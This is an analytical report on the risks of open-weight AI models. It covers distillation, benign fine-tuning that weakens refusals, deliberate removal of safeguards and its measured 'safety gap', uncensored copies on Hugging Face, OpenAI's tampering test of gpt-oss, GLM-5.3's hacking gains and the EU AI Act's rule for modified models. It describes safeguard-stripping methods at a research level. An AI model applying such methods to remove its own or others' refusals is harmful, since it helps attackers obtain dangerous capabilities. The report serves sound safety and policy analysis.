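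CAISI also didn't test whether distillation caused the weakness. That would require comparing two versions of a model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without. Z.AI and DeepSeek are both on the agencies' list, yet their models behaved quite differently under jailbreaks, which suggests each developer's safety training matters a good deal.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a better idea of how much dangerous capability such a model has. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected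 systems.

On 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so the study doesn't compare how often the models refuse.

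The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model falls short on the hardest tasks. This is possible because a student model has access only to its teacher's outputs, but a company with less computing power might fall short anyway. Either way, Kimi K3 has less offensive capability than the strongest American models, so in the terms used for ash, its enrichment factor is below 1. Control over its use has been lost, however, because Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Anzen Research, 2026), and no American or Chinese company can now monitor everyone who uses them.

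### Safeguards weakened by accident

A model can lose safeguards even when nobody intends it to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both became less safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of harmless instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, so the problem is not confined to models with open weights.

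Later work found the same effect with other harmless material. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a study in which training on school mathematics weakened Llama-2's refusals, much as it did in Shang and colleagues' distilled student models. It also cites evidence that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical notation weaken safety the most. Three years after the first experiments, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) still treats the effect as an open problem and notes that the choice of harmless examples matters.

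A company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions may therefore publish a less safe version without knowing it. Checking the new training data for harmful content would not reveal the problem.

### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability someone gains by deliberately removing a model's safeguards. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, and the safety gap as the increase in this capability once the safeguards are gone.

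Testing this directly would require a set of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be hazardous. The researchers used a substitute:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by another AI model. The researchers wrote 283 such requests for biology with the help of a language model.

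The researchers removed the safeguards from five Llama-3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. As released, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Afterwards they complied with up to 95%, and their accuracy hardly changed. Meta's safety training had taught the models to refuse such requests but had not removed their knowledge of biology.

Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If removing refusals raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both models, the safety gap would be 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 for the largest. In this example, the gap grows only because the larger model has more knowledge. Removing its refusals is therefore more dangerous, even if they work just as well as the smaller model's.

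The formula probably understates this growth because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model with no knowledge of biology would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions by guessing, and its gap would be about 0.23 if its compliance rose by the same amount. The largest model scores 60 points above chance, twice the smallest model's 30.

In other ways, the measure may exaggerate. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a model might answer harmless test questions well and dangerous ones badly. Fine-tuning also made the models 10 to 30 percentage points worse at simple trivia, although the loss was smaller in larger models and another method avoided it. The study covered only two model families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

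The unchanged accuracy also suggests that an altered copy contains no more knowledge than the model did before its safety training. Removing the safeguards therefore restores roughly the original hazard.

### How many altered copies are there?

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts altered models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 models with safeguards deliberately removed. Others then uploaded 8,164 copies compressed to fit on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 for each altered model.

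Uploads of originals rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before November 2025 to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies.

These counts are approximate. An AI model sorted 17,727 search results into categories, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The figures cover entries on the site, several of which may contain the same weights, and exclude private copies and other repositories.

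These counts alone are a poor measure of danger. About 41% of the entries are models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on laptops but are much smaller than the models in which Dombrowski and colleagues found the largest safety gaps. Some altered models also still refuse some requests. In an earlier study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, 8,608 such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

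10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models. The AI classifier labeled 411 of them (25%) explicitly malicious, including tools for committing fraud or writing malware. The others included general chatbots, document-processing software and security tools with both legitimate and harmful uses.

### Use restrictions lost along the way

Many open models have licences that forbid certain uses. The developer can't enforce this technically, and the licence reaches the users of a derivative only if whoever uploads the derivative repeats it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how often that happens. They collected data on 2.14 million Hugging Face entries in October 2025 and found 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use. They traced 133,812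 descendants up to ten steps away, where a step might be fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model.

The share of models showing visible evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps from the original. At that rate, about a fifth of models would still show it after three steps. Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions applied. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original. The share then fluctuated, and it was 9% at the seventh step.

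Few people use models that far down the chain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models modified two or more times received 7% of downloads, compared with 21% for models fine-tuned once. For most users, the losses at the first step matter more than those at the seventh.

Other studies found similar losses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 2 million models, found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation to the next. This happened even though Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of moves from model to software application dropped restrictive terms. Sometimes the original developer makes the terms easy to miss. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient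 for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but does not mention it in the documentation published with them.

The description of the Khian Sea's cargo changed in much the same way, from incinerator ash to fertiliser, but the ash stayed the same. A missing licence doesn't change a model's behaviour either. A derivative with no licence information may refuse the same requests as its parent, while an altered model may still carry the original licence. Xu and colleagues measured the loss of labels, not the loss of safeguards. Lost labels matter mainly to people who want to follow the rules and to regulators trying to find out who broke them.

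Xu and colleagues simulated two remedies. A rule that derived models inherit their parent's restrictions would need almost complete enforcement to work, because many chains of derived models include one with no declared terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms worked with moderate enforcement.

### Copying and recall

A metal's transfer coefficients across all of an incinerator's outputs can't add up to more than 1. Copying a model has no such limit, because each complete copy contains the whole capability and the original loses nothing. A thousand copies would have a combined transfer coefficient of 1,000. The owner may not notice that the model has been copied.

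This makes recovery much harder. Each lorryload of ash that Newcastle's council dug up and took to landfill left less on the allotments, whereas deleting one copy of a model leaves every other copy fully usable. One account was responsible for 936 of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. The account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere, without saying how many.

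Better figures exist for image models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines models that users of the forum 4chan shared for making sexual images, often of real people. Almost all the links led to one archive. Of the models there, 63% had at some point disappeared from the site that first hosted them, but anyone could still download them. Deleting a model at the source therefore often fails to make it unavailable, though the 63% isn't the survival rate for all deleted models, because the archive exists to preserve them.

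With distillation, the teacher's developer can at least intervene during the copying, though it can't recover answers a competitor has already saved. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The US agencies advise companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to slightly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.

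Copies of a model are also less alarming than ash because a second copy adds little for someone who already has one, whereas a second gram of cadmium in a garden adds to the harm of the first. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of the hazard, and how easily people can find and run one probably matters more. 10a Labs found that new applications using altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began before the surge in new altered models and coincided with improvements in a service that lets people install a model with a single command. Removing altered models from the most convenient sites could therefore reduce casual use, though a determined person would still find a copy.

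## gpt-oss and GLM-5.3: testing open-weight models before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a tampering test has to come before release. OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. A year later, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected.

### What a test of the released version misses

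Developers of open models have often estimated a model's danger by reporting its refusal rate on unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of its gpt-oss test, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this rate describes only the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker will use a modified one.

In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss scored 0% on a set of long questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added training in biology, it scored above the experts' estimated 20%.

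The lower bound from testing a released version is therefore least informative when the model refuses most. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. SaferAI's scores for GLM-5.2 were thus a reasonable measure of its ability, but little can be learned from the unfinished benchmark about what Claude could do without safeguards, though this matters less while Claude's weights stay private.

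### How OpenAI tampered with gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability.

They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and to answer public and internal question sets, including the WMDP questions. Early trials had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

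The hacking version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. It had a command line, standard hacking tools and a browser, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

The imagined attacker was skilled, could collect specialised data and had perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is about $8.4 million, within a seven-figure budget. The assumption that such an attacker couldn't build the model must therefore rest mainly on expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts.

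### The scores

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts, with o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Tampered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
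| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher benchmark | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

Wallace and colleagues found that the tampered model was one point better than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and worse on the other three tests. In the model card, which used the final release version instead of a near-final one, o3 also led on the multiple-choice questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average across these, the tampered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

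Tampering improved hacking ability much less. On professional-level challenges, the hacking version scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested whether models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints.

The original model never refused these tasks, so the hacking version had no refusals to remove. The model mostly failed because it managed its time poorly, had trouble with its tools and gave up too soon, and more practice at hacking puzzles didn't fix these problems. Repeated attempts might have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures,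 but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably could not.

### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI based its argument on two comparisons. The first was with the "High" capability level defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this level by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the tampered gpt-oss was generally no better than o3. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High.

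This leaves little margin in biology, because o3 was close to the threshold. The evaluation organisation METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, points out that o3 beat the expert benchmark in three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published laboratory procedures, so the conclusion depended heavily on that test. An early version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model.

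The second comparison was with models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that the release would add little. But on the unpublished procedures, gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin, even before tampering. OpenAI had not tampered with the other models or given them the same tools, so their worst case was probably higher than their scores, and the comparison would tend to overstate the danger gpt-oss added.

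The answer to this second question changed during OpenAI's testing, when other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio had found that the tampered gpt-oss generally outperformed DeepSeek R1, but in follow-up tests OpenAI found the two new models competitive with it. Publishing gpt-oss therefore added less danger than it would have a short time earlier, even though the model was no less capable.

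### The tester's skill and budget

Even a tampering test may not find the greatest danger. Tse and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Che and colleagues, write that tampering provides a tighter upper bound. That is reasonable for attacks that use only prompts, since someone who can change the weights can usually get more out of a model, but it doesn't hold for an attacker who is better at tampering than the tester. OpenAI's model card accordingly describes its hacking scores as probable lower bounds.

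Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. They used little training data and simple tools. They also didn't train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, though they say that doing so might have made it more dangerous. This omission matters because the Deep Ignorance filter cost only about $11,500 to run, so an attacker with several million dollars could afford to search the web for similar material.

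They did find indirect evidence that putting documents back might achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. After the same training against refusals, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. But halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, so this is weak evidence about the documents that the filter removed completely.

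A weak tester can also mistake a fragile safeguard for a strong one. Tse and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who warned in 2024 that common tests of tamper resistance made safeguards look more durable than they were. A safeguard may survive one fine-tuning recipe and fail under another, so a tester who tries only the first will report that it held. Two years later, Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* still describes defences that fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

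It helps to state in advance which attacker a test is meant to represent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave this vague, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang proposes describing the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the test starts, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial.

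OpenAI's description of its attacker leaves out some routes to a dangerous model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the new model, which others then misuse. Neither the start-up nor the people who misuse its model fit OpenAI's description, and METR's review didn't cover this scenario.

### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

Open models have since moved well beyond gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index of AI ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, level with the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026).

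Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but kept the weights private while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security organisations evaluated the model before Z.AI published the weights on 28 August.

The company's own figures explain the caution. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reproduces them from the model card:

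| Hacking test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), but it was worse than both at turning flaws into working attacks.

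Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the first and largest stage. The ExploitGym score more than tripled, and the card says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Tampering tests are meant to predict what further training could do to an existing model, but a test that gave GLM-5.2 only a short round of fine-tuning would probably have badly underestimated its hacking potential.

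OpenAI's finding that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking is therefore weak evidence about other models or longer training. But Z.AI is a full development team, and its post-training may have cost more than most attackers could spend.

The delay gave defenders a head start, because selected partners could use GLM-5.3 to look for software flaws before everyone else had it. A flaw stays fixed once the maintainers have repaired it and users have updated. But two weeks is short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks such systems, summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 was used to write working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks were based on security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

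*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after Z.AI's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Z.AI, which has a commercial interest in the opposite one.

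GLM-5.3 had few formal restrictions after publication. IT之家 reports that the licence lets anyone fine-tune the model and requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service.

### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework by Tse and colleagues for deciding whether and how to release open-weight models, which it sorts into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, whose remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm. The developer should release a yellow model gradually or with restrictions, for example to approved researchers or through its own servers. A red model has crossed a line that the developer considers unacceptable, such as a specified level of help with biological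 weapons, and the developer must stop its release until it has evaluated the model again.

The yellow zone is the difficult one for open weights. A developer can restrict access to a closed model indefinitely, but releasing an open model gradually only delays the loss of control.

Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. They also call for new tests after any material change in training data, post-training, design, tool access or release method. GLM-5.3 shows why post-training belongs on that list. A developer who relied on the tests of GLM-5.2 because the base model was the same would have missed most of the change in hacking ability.

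The framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.AI, so the company is helping to judge its own release. For this example, the framework cites Z.AI's statement of 14 August, made two weeks before the weights came out. The example gives the order of the steps, from selected partners to wider access to publication, but not the evaluation results or the model's zone. The framework reserves full publication for models in the green zone, which must pose an acceptable risk even with their safeguards removed. A staged release doesn't show that GLM-5.3 meets this standard.

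### Total danger or added danger?

OpenAI's second comparison measured marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The case for this measure is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one. Withholding it also deprives security teams and researchers of a model they could run and adapt on their own machines.

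The main objection is that small increases add up. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology, and developers ignore any increase below five points. After ten releases the score has risen by 30 points, yet no single increase has reached the threshold. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold.

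The choice of baseline can also decide the result. GLM-5.3 is a large advance on GLM-5.2 in hacking, but its general ability only matches that of Kimi K3, another open model. GLM-5.3 is slightly better than the best closed models at finding flaws and worse at exploiting them, but closed models are a questionable baseline because their developers can refuse service to an attacker. A developer who is free to choose the baseline after seeing the scores can probably find one that makes the added danger look small.

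A limit on total danger avoids this problem, but it can lead to decisions that seem pointless, such as holding back a model when a slightly better one is already public. It is still the safer rule for the most severe harms, because a developer who considers only marginal risk never has a reason to be the one who stops. Marginal risk is more useful below that limit, for deciding how much to test and delay a release.

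### Which models deserve a full test?

Tampering tests are too expensive to run on every open model. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning costs make the tests especially hard to apply across the thousands of models on public sites, where designs vary and new models arrive continuously.

The usual answer is to match the effort to the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the context of use, instead of a general preference for open or closed models. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, models that surpass the best closed ones need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, models level with them need standard tests, and models well below them need only light checks. GLM-5.3 could belong in either of the top two groups, depending on whether one uses CyberGym or the general index.

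Ranking models against the frontier has another weakness when the frontier is becoming more dangerous. A model well below the best closed systems of 2026 might still exceed the level OpenAI considered High in 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach that level. Models should therefore get light checks only if their capabilities fall below a fixed ceiling, no matter how far they trail the frontier.

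Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that tests should be proportional to risk and designed for open weights. They checked 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria of their own. One family met all four, and most met none. Too little testing of capable models is therefore a more pressing problem than too much testing of harmless ones.

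### What a leaching test has that these tests lack

The American ash test has a fixed procedure and a numerical limit, but AI developers have agreed on neither.

OpenAI chose its own training method, data and stopping point, and published only an outline to avoid instructing attackers. It tested mainly one kind of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want testers to consider many other changes, including deleting parts of a model, merging it with another and distilling it. Without an agreed procedure, nobody can tell how much of the difference between two companies' results comes from the models rather than the testers.

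A fixed procedure would have drawbacks too. Attack methods improve quickly, and developers might train models to resist only the listed attacks, much as incinerator operators could pass the leaching test by mixing their ashes. A sensible compromise would be for every developer to run a fixed minimum set of attacks, report the results in the same way, and then make an open-ended attempt to do worse damage.

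The missing limit is easier to supply. OpenAI had numerical benchmarks for human experts, but it made the final decision through what it called a holistic process. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't reveal them or the reasoning behind them. Tse and colleagues also recommend a holistic judgement that considers how well society could withstand misuse.

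Developers can reasonably argue for using judgement instead of fixed limits, because most of these tests use harmless substitutes and no score corresponds exactly to a real attack. But the American limits for lead and cadmium also rest on a rough assumption about dilution. Even a rough limit, if published in advance, would prevent a developer from deciding what counts as failure after seeing the result.

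There is also no independent laboratory with the right to test a model before release. OpenAI did more than most developers by consulting METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. But it considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and by its own count it acted on 11 of 22. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release the model.

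American incinerator operators also arrange their own ash tests, but another laboratory can sample the same ash and repeat the published procedure. Outsiders can similarly test open-weight models after release, since anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss or GLM-5.3 and try to make it more dangerous. Epoch AI's report on the Firefox attacks appeared two months after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. By then Z.AI could no longer withhold the model, though browser developers could still respond by shipping their fixes faster.

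## The EU AI Act's rule for modified models: who must test again

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can change the model in ways the developer's tests did not cover. In the European Union, whether they must test the result depends on whether they count as the model's "provider". The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market under their own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who fine-tuned it becomes a provider.

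### The one-third rule

The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office, answered that question in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change usually counts as significant if it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

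Two other thresholds determine what a provider has to do. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or create images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm on a large scale. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce that risk.

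Someone whose changes to an ordinary model cross the one-third threshold therefore only has to document those changes and the new training data. If it is a systemic-risk model, they take on the full duties, including testing, and must notify the Commission.

The draft rule was stricter. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the Commission first proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, above which whoever modified a model would become the provider of the modified version. In the final version, the threshold depends on the size of the original model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists no change to the one-third rule.

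### The computing needed to cross the line

The guidelines give an approximate formula for the computing used to train a large language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^25 operations. A modifier who used more than a third of that, 1 × 10^25, would become the provider of the modified model. If the modifier could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit would drop to a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

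Far smaller changes can remove a model's safeguards, and in research described earlier, fewer than 100 examples were enough. The first row of the table assumes 100 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times. The second row applies the longest attack in the Deep Ignorance experiments to the hypothetical model.

| Modification | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the one-third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
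| Removing refusals | 500,000 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.00001% |
| Trying to restore filtered biology | 305 million | 7.3 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| Reaching the limit | 4.2 trillion | 1 × 10^25 | 100% |

The first modification would have to be about eight million times larger to make its author a provider. Both attacks would also have fallen below the fixed limit in the draft. Some methods of removing refusals edit the weights directly and need almost no training.

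Reaching the limit would also be expensive. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training compute is about 700,000 processor-hours, or $2.8 million at the $4 an hour assumed earlier.

### Why the Commission chose computing

The amount of computing is fairly easy to estimate, and the European Commission wanted criteria that many different companies could check for themselves. It expects a modification of this size to change a model noticeably and to involve enough new data to be worth documenting. It made the limit relative because the same fine-tuning data requires more computing on a larger model. Under a fixed limit, fine-tuning on the same data could make someone the provider of a large model but not of a small one.

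The Commission also wanted to exclude most modifiers. Its *General FAQ* says the high threshold lets developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and describe the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will alter the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee at least some changes below the limit, and fine-tuning that removes refusals is among the most predictable. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, similarly finds that responsibility for a smaller modification seems to stay with the original provider, even though someone else made it. Orrick notes a possible exception for a modified model sold under the modifier's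 own name or trademark.

The rule therefore measures the size of a change, while American ash law depends on whether the material leaving the plant fails a test. The amount of computing is a poor substitute for such a test. Z.AI's post-training more than tripled the GLM series' score on one hacking benchmark without changing the base model. If another company had done the same work with less than a third of the original computing, it would have had no new duties under the indicator. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original computing, without any of them reaching the threshold.

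Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined a more direct approach for the Commission's research centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. A regulator could compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or their answers to individual questions. This requires extensive testing, so they also considered indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amounts of computing and data used. They recommended experiments to check whether these indicators predict changes in behaviour. They doubted that anyone would soon be able to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model.

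Measuring behaviour would show whether a model had changed only if the tests included the right questions. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama models, the models' accuracy on harmless biology questions hardly changed. A comparison of general abilities might therefore have classified the altered copies as the same model, but comparing answers to openly dangerous requests would have revealed the difference.

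### Distilled models

A company that trains a student model from scratch on the outputs of another company's model is, like any other developer, the student's provider if the student is large enough. The one-third rule doesn't apply. Many developers instead fine-tune an existing open model on a teacher's answers. The student then looks like a modification of the open model, and the relevant limit is a third of the compute used to train that open model.

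In both cases, the guidelines explicitly exclude the computing used to train the teacher, the model whose answers are copied. They include the computing used to generate private training text when a provider works out whether a model has passed 10^25 operations. They also include the computing used to train any weights that a developer reuses or merges into a new model.

Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter student on one trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model above. This training takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, less than half the usual threshold for a general-purpose model. Generating the text takes roughly 8 × 10^23 more. The total is under a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, although the teacher's training compute is three times above it.

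Ignoring the compute used to train the teacher is defensible because it is a poor predictor of what the student can do. A student may lack a capability that its teacher has, or be less safe than its teacher. But some small students will be more capable than expected from their own training compute. The Commission can individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk, if it learns of the model in time.

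The distinction may matter less for the companies that Anthropic and the American agencies accused of distilling Claude. A company that trains its own model with more than 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe has the full duties, even if the model learned from another company's outputs.

A company's own distilled models seem to fall under a different rule. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation when explaining why it defines "model" broadly. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that the one-third limit applies only to outside modifiers. Z.AI, for instance, could not use that limit to avoid reassessing GLM-5.3 if GLM-5.2 already counted as a systemic-risk model.

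Distillation is one of several ways around rules that set thresholds for training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below these thresholds. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more compute each time the model answers. Regulators would also struggle to catch a developer that misreported its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical system for checking reported figures or detecting evasion through distillation and fine-tuning.

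### What the first provider must do

Since most modifiers have no duty to test, the original provider's tests matter more. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties apply even to models released under an open licence, though such a licence can exempt a smaller model's provider from some documentation.

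The European Commission also does not accept planned or existing safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the systemic-risk category. This is sensible for open-weight models, whose safeguards rarely last.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into specific measures. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their general safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model. Measure 5.1 calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. For an open model, this suggests a tampering test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

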